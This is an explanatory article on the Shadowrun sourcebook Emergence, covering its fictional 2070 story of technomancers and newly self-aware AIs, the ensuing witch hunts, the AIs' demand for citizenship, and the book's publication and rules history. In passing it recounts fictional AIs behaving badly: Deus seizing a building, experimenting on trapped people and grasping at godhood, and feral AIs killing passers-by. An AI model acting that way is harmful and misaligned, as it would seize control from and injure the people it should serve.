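# Shadowrun: Emergence and its story of public backlash against AIs and technomancers

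## The book and the world in which it is set

*Emergence* is a campaign sourcebook for *Shadowrun*, a tabletop role-playing game that combines cyberpunk science fiction with magic. The American company Catalyst Game Labs published it for the game's Fourth Edition. The story is set in 2070, when the public learns that some people, called technomancers, can operate computer networks with their minds alone, and that some computer programs have become self-aware. The discovery leads to panic, persecution, and an argument about who counts as a person.

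In a tabletop role-playing game, a few people make up a story together. Each player decides what one character does, while a gamemaster describes the world and plays everyone else in it. Dice rolls settle uncertain outcomes. The publisher first sells a rulebook and then, for years, further books that add places, people and events. *Shadowrun* has grown this way since the American company FASA published the first edition in 1989. Its calendar moves forward as the books come out, and events in one book become history in the next. The story of *Emergence* therefore depends a good deal on what had already happened in earlier books.

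### Shadowrunners, megacorporations and the Matrix

The game's timeline diverges from real history in 1999. Magic and dragons return in 2011, and human families begin to have elf and dwarf children. Ten years later, a tenth of humanity turns into orks and trolls. The game calls all these peoples metahumans. They live in a high-technology future of implants and company towns. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Shadowrun* (2015), this mixture of magic and technology appealed greatly to many players but drew criticism from William Gibson, the novelist most closely associated with cyberpunk.

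Megacorporations, companies with legal powers close to those of a state, hold most of the power. In Phoenix Gaming Club's *Reference* (2009), a timeline the club compiled for its players, American courts create them through two rulings. The first, in 1999, allows companies to keep private armed forces. The second, in 2000, gives multinationals the same rights and privileges as foreign governments. A large corporation is therefore free of national law on its own land, and the only authority above it is a court that the ten biggest corporations run.

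Such companies constantly steal from one another and cannot risk getting caught, so they hire shadowrunners, outside criminals who do deniable jobs called runs. A run may be a data theft, a break-in, sabotage or the removal of a valuable employee from a rival. Most player characters are shadowrunners, so players usually experience the events of 2070 as hired criminals.

Many runs go through the Matrix, the setting's worldwide computer network. In the first three editions it ran on cables. A user plugged a portable machine, the cyberdeck, into a socket in the head and experienced the network as a three-dimensional place, where hostile security programs could damage the user's brain. The Fourth Edition replaced this system in 2005. Catalyst Game Labs' *Fourth Edition FAQ* (2012) says the designers completely overhauled the rules but left the setting mostly alone, apart from updating the Matrix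 and moving the date to 2070. They updated the Matrix largely because, by 2005, a future in which hackers had to plug in looked dated. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction credits the new edition with bringing the game's imaginary technology closer to real technology.

The Matrix of 2070 is wireless and everywhere. Each electronic device is a small node in it, and the devices a person carries, which can include a gun, form a personal network around a commlink, a combined pocket computer and telephone. Most people use the Matrix through augmented reality, which adds computer images and sounds to what they see and hear around them. Technomancers can reach the Matrix without any equipment, and through it other people's belongings, possibly including their weapons, so the fear of them is partly reasonable.

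### The Crash of 2064 and the people it changed

In the fiction, the old Matrix ended in the Crash of 2064. The publisher's description of *Emergence* on Paizo's *Shadowrun* page begins with this crash, which ruined millions of lives. Some users died in the Matrix or went insane. Others lost everything they owned or every record of their identity. Phoenix Gaming Club dates the crash to 2063 and the start of the wireless network to 2064, but the publisher's date is the one to follow.

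A small number of people, called technomancers, came out of the Crash able to affect the new Matrix with their minds. Earlier editions of the game had otaku, a few hackers who could enter the old wired Matrix without a cyberdeck. When the designers made the network wireless, they reworked the otaku into technomancers, who need no hardware at all. Technomancers' abilities come from a force called Resonance, which is also the name of the game score that measures their strength. They can call up sprites, digital beings that serve them roughly as spirits serve a magician. Nobody in the setting fully understands how these abilities work, and they may be partly magical.

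Some technomancers do not know what they are. TV Tropes, a fan-written wiki, gives the comic example of one who had fixed up her motorcycle before she noticed that her commlink was off. During the panic, neighbours cannot pick out technomancers by sight, because they have no pointed ears or tusks, and some would deny being technomancers in good faith.

Technomancers were part of the Fourth Edition from 2005, so players knew about them well before *Emergence* made them front-page news in the fiction. For players, the interest lies in watching a surprised public find out about them in 2070.

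### Deus, and why people might already fear AIs

The book's other newcomers are AIs. In *Shadowrun*, an AI in the full sense is a program that has become an independent mind. Earlier editions had only a handful, all immensely powerful. A Paizo customer who reviewed *Emergence* calls these earlier AIs "god like" and contrasts them with the new kind, which evolved from normal programs.

The most important example is the AI Deus. According to Phoenix Gaming Club, Deus seized the Renraku Arcology in Seattle in 2059, a town-sized building owned by the megacorporation Renraku, and began to experiment on the people trapped inside. Some years later it tried to use Resonance to become a god, but the attempt ended in its own destruction and the Crash. FanPro, which published *Shadowrun* between FASA and Catalyst, devoted a book to this episode, *System Failure* (2005). The bookseller Schweitzer Online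 says that in the German edition, *Systemausfall* (2005), a psychopathic AI, thought dead, tries again to become a god of the Matrix while an apocalyptic terrorist organisation prepares a global attack. Deus was therefore probably not solely responsible for the Crash, although the club's one-line account doesn't mention the terrorists.

By 2070 the best-known AI in the setting's history had held a town's worth of people captive and then played a part in wrecking the global network. It had also reached for Resonance, the force that technomancers draw on. Anyone who knew this had a reason, if not a good one, to lump technomancers and AIs together as remnants of the Crash. It is hard to say how many people did know, because a timeline written for players includes facts that an ordinary citizen of 2070 might have heard only as rumour, or not at all.

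People in the setting also have a long record of turning on whole groups. Phoenix Gaming Club lists the forced removal of Native Americans to "re-education camps" throughout 2010, after a small band of radicals launched a missile. Panic and extreme human rights abuses followed when orks and trolls appeared in 2021. Only two years later, in 2023, the United States Supreme Court gave all metahumans equal protection under the law. Mobs still persecuted and murdered hundreds of thousands of them in 2039, in worldwide riots called the Night of Rage. A player who remembers this history will expect trouble when another new kind of person appears, and will not assume that a favourable ruling will end it.

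### Who made the book, and when

Rob Boyle was one of the writers of *Emergence*. According to Le GROG's *Robert 'Rob' Boyle* (2011), a biography that the French role-playing site translated from Boyle's own website, he spent eight years as a developer of *Shadowrun*, six of them as lead developer, and shared responsibility for designing the Fourth Edition. A developer plans the books and keeps them consistent with one another. Boyle had also worked on *Renraku Arcology: Shutdown*, FASA's 1998 book about the building that the AI Deus took over, so he had experience with the setting's earlier AIs before *Emergence* introduced a humbler kind. In the same biography he describes himself as a transhumanist, someone who favours changing human bodies and minds through technology. This is weak evidence of the book's sympathies, since Boyle was only one of several writers and a sympathetic author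 can still write a hostile crowd.

Sources differ on when *Emergence* was published. Le GROG lists January 2007, but it lists January for so many of Boyle's books that the month is probably a placeholder. Other lists also have 2007, while some references have 2008. The line's cyberware manual, *Augmentation*, is similarly dated November 2007 in one list and January 2008 in another. The ISBN of *Emergence* is 978-0-9792047-5-3, and its list price was $24.99. Its AbeBooks entry includes the tagline "An Evolutionary Upgrade".

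Paizo lists *Emergence* as product 26301, while another shop, Dragon's Trove, lists it as 26011. Paizo's number is almost certainly right. In Catalyst's numbering, the third digit shows the type of book, with 3 for a general sourcebook and 0 for a core rulebook, and *Emergence* is not a core rulebook. The next campaign book, *Ghost Cartels*, is 26302. FanPro had numbered its Fourth Edition books in sequence from 26000, so 26011 may be left over from that older scheme.

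Schweitzer Online's *Emerenz* (2007), a listing with the title misspelt, describes a 160-page German paperback published in March 2007. That date cannot be right, because it would put the translation before any secure date for the original. A publisher seems to have announced the book and never issued it. The ISBN begins with the same digits as FanPro's German books, and the German line then lost its publisher. According to posts from 2008 that Das Blutschwerter-Team gathered for a German gaming forum in *Allgemein Shadowrun-RSS*, Pegasus Spiele took over the licence that August after a long dry spell, and its chief editor, Tobias Hamelmann, named *Emergenz* among the books to follow the first releases. A translation still on the schedule in the second half of 2008 is unlikely to have been on sale since March 2007. The page count comes from the same doubtful listing, so it is no guide to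 the length of the English book.

Black Book Éditions' *Catalogue 2010* (2010) lists the French translation, *Émergence*, at €29.90, with the ISBN 978-2-915847-30-7. Its description, like the English one, focuses on technomancers, paranoia and a witch hunt, and neither mentions AIs. Customers learned about that half of the story from reviews or the book itself. The omission suggests that the publishers thought persecuted humans would be easier to sell.

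### Forum posts, adventure ideas and rules

Much of *Emergence* consists of documents from its fictional world. Its main narrators are the members of JackPoint, an online forum, who post, comment and argue as the year goes on. News items from 2070 show what the public was hearing. The reviewer for Paizo praises the writers for telling "the whole thing" this way.

No neutral narrator confirms or corrects what these people say. JackPoint's members and the journalists can be mistaken or frightened, or have something to gain. *Shadowrun* has long used unreliable narrators. *The Neo-Anarchist's Guide to the Awakened*, an apparently fan-made Second Edition sourcebook, says that "as usual" the gamemaster decides how accurate the rumours and comments are. A forum post calling technomancers dangerous is therefore good evidence that the writers wanted that opinion in the book, but poor evidence that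 technomancers are dangerous and no evidence that the writers thought so. The same caution applies to posts in favour of AI rights, which a sympathetic reader is more likely to take at face value.

Black Book Éditions explains in its notes on the revised rulebook for the game's twentieth anniversary that the official history now includes the events of *Emergence*. The exposure of the technomancers is therefore an established fact of the setting, even where the forum's explanations of it remain uncertain.

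The book's adventure ideas are short outlines of runs that a gamemaster can develop into an evening's play. The Paizo reviewer stresses that they are not a connected series, though a group could string them together. Most take place in Seattle and Hong Kong, which the earlier sourcebook *Runner Havens* describes in detail. The outlines show what the writers expected shadowrunners to do during the panic, and for whom. Each group determines the outcome through play, and can refuse a job without breaking the story.

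The game's rules fix what a character can be and do in play, and no narrator's bias affects them. In the Fourth Edition, for example, a player may give a character latent magical talent or latent technomancer talent, but not both. Catalyst Game Labs confirms this in its FAQ and adds that neither can be combined with any other trait that confers a Magic or Resonance score. The rule does not explain why, and people in the setting can still dispute whether technomancers are a kind of magician. Similarly, a rule that lets someone play an AI makes the AI a possible protagonist, with choices and a stake in what happens, but it is not an argument that an AI deserves the rights of a citizen. The rules are not absolute either, since the publisher tells players who object to its martial arts rules to settle the matter with their gamemaster.

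## The story: exposure, panic and the demand for rights

Most of the main events of *Emergence* happen in Seattle and Hong Kong. In March 2069, according to TV Tropes' timeline of the setting, two earthquakes put much of Los Angeles under water and killed more than 100,000 people. They also set off Mount Rainier, which covered Seattle in ash. As 2070 began, Seattle's residents would also remember the Renraku Arcology, where Deus had held people captive eleven years before.

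The publisher's description, which Paizo and AbeBooks carry, gives the premise in a paragraph. Paizo's reviewer and Ipissimus, who wrote a long account on the role-playing forum EN World in a thread titled *Shadowrun: Emergence*, give more detail. They agree on the outline of the year, but none of the three sources gives dates for the events within it.

### Technomancers reach the front page

Technomancers probably come to light before AIs, since both readers tell the story in that order. The public seems to learn about technomancers gradually, with time for rumours to grow between news stories, although the publisher's phrase "front-page news" suggests a single scoop. Paizo's reviewer says that technomancers become public knowledge "over the course of 2070", and Ipissimus mentions a timeline of news reports and local events.

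It is a little odd that technomancers are news in 2070, because TV Tropes dates the first worldwide reports of their forerunners, the otaku, to 31 December 2055. The otaku were children who spoke of an experience they called the Deep Resonance. They were seen as a curiosity, though, and the network they used was wired. By 2070 everyone carries a device connected to the network, and a technomancer can reach it from across the street. People had also learned from the Crash of 2064 how much they could lose when the Matrix failed.

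According to Ipissimus, a mixed group of hackers and technomancers provides JackPoint's running commentary, so some of the people in the headlines are also narrators.

Characters in the setting have good reason to prefer the commentary to official statements. According to TV Tropes, giant insect spirits overran Chicago in August 2055, and the government walled off part of the city, blamed a plague and censored the press. That December, the operators of the Nexus, a computer system in Denver, checked a leaked file and broadcast the truth over Shadowland, the hackers' network that preceded JackPoint. A veteran who doubts an official statement about technomancers is drawing on this kind of experience. But hackers also have an obvious interest in playing down the dangers of hacking, so their doubts warrant some skepticism too.

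### The witch hunts

The publisher says the news leads to widespread paranoia and witch hunts, but neither the publisher nor the two readers say whether police, companies or mobs do the hunting. The nearest precedent came in 2061, when Halley's Comet passed and people around the world suddenly changed shape. Some bathers in the Ganges developed elephant or monkey traits, or blue and gold skin. The game calls such people changelings.

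Governments moved against them within weeks, according to TV Tropes. The German state of Württemberg put them in quarantine camps. The Philippines deported them to an island. Britain ordered them to register, and many refused and vanished into the fringes of society. In Washington, the Humanis Policlub, an anti-metahuman organisation, demonstrated for their detention and segregation, and the demonstration became a riot. They had some defenders. The elf Ehran the Scribe, a public figure, called for calm, and the activist Rohit Talwar died trying to protect a changeling from a street gang, which also killed the changeling.

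Players can see from this what "witch hunt" can mean in this world, though it doesn't prove that anyone built camps for technomancers in 2070.

A changeling with blue skin cannot hide, and nobody would mistake an ordinary person for one, but technomancers have no outward mark. A government that wanted to register them would need volunteers or informers. Anyone could accuse a neighbour, who would have no easy way to disprove it. The panic can therefore reach people with no unusual abilities, which makes "witch hunt" a better description of 2070 than of 2061.

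Technomancers presumably want to stay free and go on living among other people. Those on JackPoint can speak for themselves, and first-person testimony has changed opinion in the setting before. In 2057, someone smuggled the diaries of Tamir Grey, a refuge worker who had become a flesh-eating ghoul, out of the sealed part of Chicago. According to TV Tropes, the diaries won ghouls sympathy across the country. But JackPoint is a forum for criminals, so its technomancers are more likely to win sympathy from the game's players than from voters in 2070.

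### What the megacorporations want

Ipissimus describes political and economic "jockeying for position" among the megacorporations once the news is out, but doesn't name any of them. Readers have to infer the corporations' motives from the wider setting, which gives them reasons to act in two different ways.

A technomancer threatens every wireless system a company owns, and the big companies already know what one exceptional intruder can do. According to TV Tropes, in April 2057 an immortal elf called Leonardo broke into the central computers of the eight largest megacorporations at once and shut them down for 15 seconds. Two hours later Leonardo did it again and demanded 20 billion nuyen, the setting's main currency.

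A company might also want to employ technomancers. It could hold or shelter them on its own land, where national law does not apply, and they might find it hard to tell whether they were being protected or imprisoned. Defending technomancers publicly could also help a company recruit them. A company that defends them may therefore be acting in its own interest, so a shadowrunner hired to "rescue" a technomancer has reason to find out who is paying.

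Hong Kong suits a plot like this because companies and politics have long been close there. In the game's history, the head of the corporation Wuxing led the movement for a free Hong Kong after Britain returned the city to China in 1997.

Ipissimus's first post also includes a cheer at the expense of someone called Halberstam. Another member replied that the post should have hidden a certain name, evidently this one, because it belongs to a key figure whom players should discover during the game. This member added that the name would mean most to veterans of the oldest editions. The cheer suggests that Halberstam is a villain who meets a bad end, but neither member gave details.

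### The AIs come out

The year's other discovery is that some programs have minds. Paizo's reviewer describes the emergence of a new type of AI, while Ipissimus writes that the "long-secret" existence of true AI is revealed to the world. Both can be right. TV Tropes counts only three AIs before the Crash and says that all three vanished in it. Lesser ones started to appear in 2070, so the new AIs can have been hidden for only a few years, although the secret that a program can become a person is much older.

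If the existence of AIs really was a secret, ordinary citizens could not have spent the 2060s afraid of them because of the Renraku Arcology. They would have known it only as a disaster in a corporate building. Then, in 2070, they could learn that self-aware programs existed and that one of them, Deus, had been behind the horrors in Seattle. That was arguably a worse introduction to AIs than an old and familiar fear would have been.

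An AI that had watched the public turn on technomancers had good reason to keep its existence secret, but frightened people would suspect the motives of a powerful being that had been hiding.

Nobody can promise that no more AIs will emerge. According to TV Tropes, self-awareness cannot be written into a program and has to arise by itself, so the most a company can do is watch its most data-intensive programs closely. Companies in the setting are thus hoping for AIs they can't design, on machines they own, and this bears directly on what the AIs ask for next.

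### The demand for citizenship

Ipissimus reports that the AIs, or at least the really smart ones, now want "citizenship and full rights as recognized sentient entities under law". Recognising an AI as sentient would mean accepting a claim about what it is, and might protect it from deletion or sale. Citizenship would make it a member of a particular state, perhaps with a vote. A government could grant recognition without citizenship, much as it protects foreign visitors who cannot vote.

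The AIs have a precedent for the larger request. According to TV Tropes, the United Canadian and American States, which includes Seattle, gave the dragon Dunkelzahn citizenship by a special act of Congress in June 2056. The country's law therefore does not require a citizen to be human, or even metahuman. The president shook Dunkelzahn's hand at the ceremony, and the president's party rose to the top of the polls. Nine months later, Dunkelzahn announced a run for president.

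The act is a weaker precedent than it looks. It covered one dragon, who was popular enough for politicians to gain from supporting it. The AIs are asking for rights for a whole class of beings during a panic, and no politician is likely to gain from supporting them. The dragon's status also didn't apply in other countries. When Quebec amended its Harmful Paranimals Act in 2061, it had to state that the amended law did not cover dragons.

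The readers do not record how the book's characters argue against the demand for rights, but the setting suggests several objections, the most obvious being that AIs are dangerous. Ipissimus says that most AIs are expert hackers by nature and that some are irresponsible, although others are law-abiding. This is a good argument for policing AIs but a poor one for denying rights to all of them, since the same description fits human hackers, who keep their citizenship.

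Ownership is the harder objection to answer. If an AI evolved from an ordinary program, some company probably owned that program and may have paid a great deal for it. Recognising the AI as a person would mean taking the company's property away, or deciding that it had stopped being property when it became self-aware. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a set of fan-written rules for a later edition, still describes corporations as regarding AIs as property. Fan rules cannot settle the official story, but they suggest that some players considered the question open. An AI running on a megacorporation's computer is also on that megacorporation's territory, where a national government that made it a citizen might have no power to protect it.

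Any law giving AIs rights would have to define which ones qualify. The new AIs range from animal-like minds to nearly human ones, and a few are so alien that TV Tropes compares them to creatures from another planet. Recognising all of them would be too broad, but recognising only those intelligent enough to ask would leave the rest unprotected.

According to Ipissimus, the AIs "want" citizenship, and neither reader mentions a government that grants it. The story seems to raise the demand without resolving it, which is convenient for a game because a gamemaster can have characters fight over it for years.

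### Losing rights and never having had them

Technomancers and AIs appear in the same headlines, but their legal positions differ. A technomancer is a human or metahuman who already has rights on paper. Locking one up without a trial violates existing law, and the remedy is to enforce it. An AI has no such law to appeal to. Until a court or parliament decides otherwise, deleting one may be no more of a crime than wiping a disk.

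In practice, the gap between technomancers and AIs may be smaller. People in the setting prove their identity with an identification number called a SIN, and according to TV Tropes, only people with a SIN can see a certified doctor. The Crash wiped out identity records and also produced the technomancers, so some of them may have lost their records on the day they gained their abilities. A technomancer without a SIN is human but has no official recognition, which is close to the AI's complaint. Many shadowrunners also lack a SIN, which gives the players' characters a reason to care.

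According to TV Tropes, some of the new AIs seem to be based on people who were trapped in the Matrix during the Crash or later, which also blurs the line between humans and AIs. Such an AI is asking for its old citizenship back if it is the same person as the human who was lost, but for something new if it is only a copy of that person's mind. A judge would have to settle that very hard question of personal identity before the legal one.

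### How reasonable is the fear?

People in the Shadowrun world have met hidden enemies before. During the presidential campaign of 2057, a wasp spirit murdered the Republican candidate, General Franklin Yeats. According to TV Tropes, his diaries then showed that he had been a "good merge", an insect spirit in a body that still looked human. People therefore had some reason to be suspicious of their neighbours. But the insect panic also harmed innocent people. When people found hives in the Sioux Nation in 2055, the resulting paranoia led to several accidental shootings.

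The fear of technomancers also has a practical basis, though a narrower one than the public might think. Ipissimus points out that any hacker in 2070 can attack almost anything wirelessly with a commlink, so technomancers are not the only people who could interfere with a stranger's car or gun. But police can disarm a hacker by taking the commlink, while a technomancer's ability is in the mind, which leaves a government few options apart from locking the person up. This probably explains why fear would turn so quickly into detention better than any special wickedness among officials does.

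Fear of technomancers is a reasonable basis for better security and for investigating actual attacks, but it doesn't justify detaining or hunting people. Technomancers are few, and being able to commit a crime doesn't make someone guilty of one.

With AIs the public has somewhat more to go on, because one sort of AI does kill people in the street.

### From a headline to a night's play

Ipissimus describes killings in Paris by feral AIs, programs with an animal's mind that look like gargoyles and prowl the city's augmented reality. They are extremely territorial. Most passers-by use augmented reality and can watch one tear a victim to shreds.

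A gamemaster could introduce this in three steps. The players first see a news report about a death in which a crowd of witnesses all swear they saw a monster. Next they read hackers' comments and learn that the monster is software, so fists don't work against it and someone has to fight it with combat programs. Then a client offers the team money to clear the street, or perhaps to catch the gargoyle alive for a company that wants to study it. By then the players know more than the newspapers have reported, and they have to decide whether to destroy the gargoyle, rescue it or kidnap it.

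Ipissimus says that gamemasters can draw plots and AI personalities from the book's news reports, as well as use its ready-made adventure outlines. They can also follow the timeline and turn the whole year into a series of adventures. Paizo's reviewer values the choice of cities because a group already based in Seattle or Hong Kong can take part in the setting's larger story without leaving home.

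The publisher promises events that may change how the runners see the world, the Matrix "and each other". Players could choose technomancers as characters, so runners hired to find a technomancer might have one on their own team.

Both readers liked the book. Ipissimus, who had been undecided about the Fourth Edition, read it from cover to cover in three hours, "like a novel", and gave it five stars as the best role-playing supplement in years, enjoying it partly for the old characters and references. Paizo's reviewer found the story engrossing but gave the book four stars out of five because adventure ideas took up only a small part of it. A few dozen more pages of them would have earned the fifth star, according to the review. The complaint is fair, since the book is for gamemasters, who need material they can run.

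Two reviews are weak evidence of how good the book is. Paizo's average of 4.00 comes from just one of them, and both reviewers cared enough about *Shadowrun* to buy the book and write about it. Readers who gave up after ten pages of forum posts had less reason to post a review. The reviews are more useful as evidence of how the book works. One reader enjoyed it chiefly as fiction, and the other enjoyed the fiction but wanted more to use in play.

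## The rules and the later books: which AIs count as persons, and what lasted

The rules of *Emergence* sort AIs into rough grades that a law on AI rights could use. The AIs that want citizenship are at the top. According to Ipissimus, the next grade is AIs with less of a mind, which a player's hacker can "wrangle", and the lowest is feral AIs, which are on the level of animals. All The Tropes, another fan-written wiki, distinguishes self-awareness from sapience. An AI can be self-aware and still have only the mind of a dog or a cat. Sapience means roughly human understanding, enough to know what a right is and ask for one.

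Ordinary programs rank below all of these, even when they act alone. A hacker can send out an agent, a program that carries out orders without supervision, but Catalyst Game Labs calls it "just a tool in a character's arsenal" in its FAQ. In one of the FAQ's examples, a hacker called Bibliofile leaves copies of an agent named Tex on two computers. The copies share an identification number, so a computer running one won't accept the other. Since the new AIs evolved from normal programs, an agent like Tex could presumably be the ancestor of one.

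*Emergence* gives gamemasters rules for creating AIs and ready-made examples, each with its own personality. The rules allow both irresponsible and law-abiding AIs, so an AI's grade describes how much it understands, not how well it behaves.

Players later used more exact names for the grades. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a set of fan Fifth Edition rules from the online play server Shadowrun Reloaded, divides AIs into four types. Metasapients reason enough like humans to cooperate with them. E-ghosts remember breathing, hunger and death, and find life without a body disorienting. The other two types, protosapients and xenosapients, are for the gamemaster only. At least some of this vocabulary is official, since the publisher's descriptions mention both e-ghosts and "protosapient creatures", although *Emergence* itself may not have used either term.

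### How the gargoyles of Paris kill

The gargoyles of Paris exist only in augmented reality, but Ipissimus explains how they can still hurt people. Implants create augmented reality by acting on the brain. A gargoyle gets past the hardware's protections, much as a security program does when it attacks a hacker, and then kills the victim's brain. Bystanders see the attack because their own implants show them the gargoyle, and presumably the blood as well.

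This is much more dangerous than augmented reality is supposed to be. According to Catalyst's FAQ, the main reason to use augmented reality is safety, because an attacker can crash the user's icon or take over the commlink but do nothing worse. Brain damage is a risk of full virtual reality, in which the Matrix replaces the user's senses, and especially of "hot sim", its most intense setting. Feral AIs may be an exception, Ipissimus may have simplified the rule, or the rule may have changed, since the publisher had almost entirely rewritten the Matrix chapter by the time of the FAQ in 2012. If the gargoyles are an exception, the public has good reason to fear them, since they kill even people who are using augmented reality.

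The FAQ's general advice on protecting implants from hackers includes turning off their wireless links, which would probably stop a gargoyle too. The victim would have to do it in time, and then go without augmented reality. A hacker who comes to fight the gargoyle can work through augmented reality, acting at the speed of the body, or use hot sim. Hot sim gives two extra dice on every Matrix action and usually more actions, but it exposes the brain to serious damage.

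A gargoyle defending its territory behaves like an animal, and the publisher, Catalyst Game Labs, later included feral AIs in *Running Wild*. Its store catalogue, *SHADOWRUN NEW*, describes the book as a guide to the setting's animals, spirits and other non-metahuman beings, including feral AIs "that may not even acknowledge metahumanity". If gargoyles are animals, destroying one is closer to shooting a dangerous bear than to executing a murderer. But some of the spirits in the book are intelligent enough for players to use as characters, so being included doesn't prove that a creature is merely an animal.

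### Which book let players be AIs

Ipissimus thought *Emergence* had a short section on AIs as player characters, but prefaced this with "Don't quote me on this". The publisher's descriptions point to a different book, *Runner's Companion* (2008). Margins' *Shadowrun Runner's Companion*, a book-listing page, includes what appears to be the original advertisement, which lists AIs, e-ghosts and free spirits "as character options for the first time ever". Catalyst's catalogue also describes the book as opening the game to "a new generation of AIs". Its description of *Unwired*, the advanced Matrix rulebook, includes AIs among the new things in the Matrix but doesn't mention playing one.

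*Runner's Companion* was therefore probably the first book with full rules for AI player characters. Ipissimus may still have seen some advice on the subject in *Emergence*, since an advertiser would ignore a single page of it. Ipissimus, who finished the book in three hours, could also have mistaken rules for creating an AI opponent for rules for playing an AI.

*Runner's Companion* also lets people play shapeshifters and the Infected, who are people a virus has turned into ghouls, vampires and the like. The designers were evidently choosing characters that somebody could enjoy playing and that a team of criminals could work with, not listing beings with legal rights. Such a character needs its own aims and the ability to make a bargain and keep or break it. Those traits are a large part of what people usually mean by a person. They don't show that an AI feels anything, and a court in the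 setting could accept that an AI has them all and still rule that it belongs to the company that built it.

An AI being unplayable is even weaker evidence that it isn't a person, because the gamemaster controls nearly every person in the setting, including every bank clerk and police officer.

Shadowrun Reloaded's *Player Rules* ban AI characters, but its AI page explains at length how to build one. One of the two is presumably out of date, which would mean the server's organisers changed their minds about what they wanted in their game. That change wouldn't make any AI in the story more or less of a person, so a rule about player characters can settle little about which AIs count as persons. One restriction in the same rules does have a moral reason. A player may not start with a character whose natural Logic is 1, because such a character might be unable to consent to shadowrunning. Applied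 to AIs, a test of consent would admit the ones that want citizenship and exclude the gargoyles.

### What technomancers can and cannot do

Technomancers are humans or metahumans, so no rules are needed to decide whether they are persons, but the rules do show how dangerous they are. In the Matrix, a technomancer's mental abilities replace a computer's ratings. Logic, for example, serves as System, the rating for a computer's operating system. According to Catalyst's FAQ, none of these ratings can exceed the technomancer's Resonance, so a technomancer with Logic 5 and Resonance 3 has a System of 3. Implants and drugs can raise Logic but not this limit. A brilliant technomancer with little Resonance is therefore weaker online than frightened neighbours might expect.

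The authorities can also jam technomancers instead of imprisoning them, which weakens the argument that locking them up is the only way to disarm them. A jammer blocks a technomancer's wireless abilities just as it blocks a commlink, and the FAQ adds that technomancers "don't like it very much". But a jammed technomancer can still reach a device through a cable and a datajack, a socket in the head.

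Technomancers have some weaknesses that hackers lack. They have no natural place to store data, so a commlink is still useful for carrying identification and money. They are also always in hot sim, while hackers can choose a safer setting, so a feral AI might be more dangerous to a technomancer than to the neighbours who fear technomancers.

### Sprites, AIs and the machines they need

Sprites differ from AIs mainly in how they arise and whom they work for. An AI arises unplanned from a program and has its own purposes. A technomancer calls up a sprite to do particular tasks. The sprite normally stays with its technomancer, who can carry it in what the FAQ calls a "biological node". The technomancer can also send it away to work alone. If it then loses its connection, the sprite continues the job until it fades away or security removes it.

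If sprites have minds, technomancers are victims of persecution who also keep servants that didn't choose to serve. The FAQ doesn't discuss whether sprites object, but it does say that spirits may complain or become insulting if a magician controls their thoughts to avoid paying for their services.

*The Ends of the Matrix* is an unofficial rewrite of the Fourth Edition's Matrix rules. Its chapter on sprites, The Gaming Den's *Sprites*, says that a sprite can pass a Turing test, meaning that people talking to it can't tell it from a human. The chapter gives three possible explanations: the sprite is sapient, something sapient is controlling it, or it follows rules so complicated that observers can't tell the difference. An AI that asks for citizenship raises the same problem, since a good enough imitation of a person would ask too.

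The rewrite also leaves unclear whether a sprite survives from one job to the next. An unregistered sprite vanishes when it finishes its tasks or after about eight hours. A technomancer can then call up a very similar one, which arrives with access to many of the technomancer's own memories, but nobody can tell whether it is the same sprite. The rewrite suggests that the difference may have "no more than religious significance", though it might matter more than that to the sprite.

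Some sprites outlast their tasks or their technomancers, and the rewrite calls these free sprites. It gives AIs nearly the same rules, with the same powers and the same dice in the Matrix, but an AI has to be based in a piece of real hardware. An AI can therefore be much easier to kill than a free sprite, because its enemies can find the mainframe and blow it up.

The dependence on hardware also strengthens the claim that AIs are property, because a company that owns the machine can threaten the AI without winning any argument about its rights. The Shadowrun Reloaded rules similarly tie AIs to hardware. Each AI has a home device, and if it has to run on a device without a network connection, its mental abilities cannot exceed what that device can process. AIs describe this as suffocating, and most consider being locked alone in a sealed server worse than death. Both sources are fan projects,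 so they are evidence of how players imagined AIs, not of the rules in *Emergence*.

Players could also make technomancers stranger. In The Gaming Den's rules for technomancers, part of the same rewrite, members of a technomancer network can message each other at any distance, even from inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. Under the official rules, a technomancer cannot communicate with a sprite without a connection to its location, so one held in a shielded cell is cut off. The fan rules would let that prisoner call for help, which makes the public's fear more reasonable and detention less useful.

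### What the later editions kept

The publisher revised the Fourth Edition rulebook for the game's twentieth anniversary. Beyond the Bundle, an archive of discounted e-book offers, dates the revision to 2009 and its setting to 2072, two years after the panic. The revised rulebook includes the events of *Emergence* in its official history. According to Black Book Éditions' list of changes, *Modifications apportées à SR4*, the chapter on everyday life also gained material on the place in society of the "Emerged", the setting's word for technomancers and others like them. The original rulebook had already covered the place of the Awakened, people with magical abilities. Technomancers were now a permanent part of society rather than a news story, though the new material may still describe discrimination against them. The list includes no similar addition about AIs.

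The Fifth Edition followed in 2013. In *Books*, its catalogue for the launch, Catalyst Game Labs told players that some older rulebooks might no longer apply but that the vast majority of the sourcebooks were still useful. That favours *Emergence*, which is mostly story. The publisher's store still sells it as a PDF for $4.99, while *Unwired* and *Runner's Companion*, which are largely rules for an edition two generations old, cost $12 each.

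AIs remained playable in the new edition. Its Matrix handbook, *Data Trails*, describes the network of 2076. According to Throat Punch Games' *Ring Side Report- RPG Review of Data Trails* (2015), it includes a brief history of AI and a section on playing an AI character. The reviewer gave it 82 per cent, praising the fiction but finding few rules. Catalyst's page for the book also advertises more options for technomancers and for deckers, the hackers who use cyberdecks. The Fourth Edition had abolished deckers in 2005, but the designers brought them back in the new edition and kept the technomancers. Bundle of Holding's *Shadowrun 5 Essentials*, an e-book offer first sold in 2019 and revived three times since, includes *Data Trails* among books for playing in 2081.

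The legal position of AIs after 2070 is harder to follow, because the publisher's descriptions of the later books do not mention a country that made them citizens or a court that rejected them. Shadowrun Reloaded gives a much fuller and bleaker account, in which the Grid Overwatch Division (GOD), which polices the Matrix, hunts AIs because any of them could become the next Deus. Its officers have an attack, Deicide, that damages an AI's core directly. AIs become shadowrunners because criminals value their talents. This fits the official setting well enough, but it is one server's version, so it cannot show that the AIs' campaign for rights failed everywhere.

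Technomancers seem to have become somewhat organised by the Sixth Edition. Catalyst's page for *Hack & Slash*, that edition's core Matrix rulebook, lists "technomancer unions" and AIs among the things found in the Matrix. These unions could be anything from labour organisations to secret alliances, but either would leave technomancers less isolated than hiding alone. The page also describes the Matrix as a place of freedom that people should preserve.

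Other books still present both groups as dangerous. Asmodee Canada's listing for *Null Value* (2025) describes a book of ten Matrix threats, including groups of technomancers and rogue AIs. It also names groups of hackers, so the book is not singling out technomancers, and "rogue" implies that other AIs are not threats. A game about crime also needs enemies, so a book of threats has little reason to cover peaceful AIs with residence permits.

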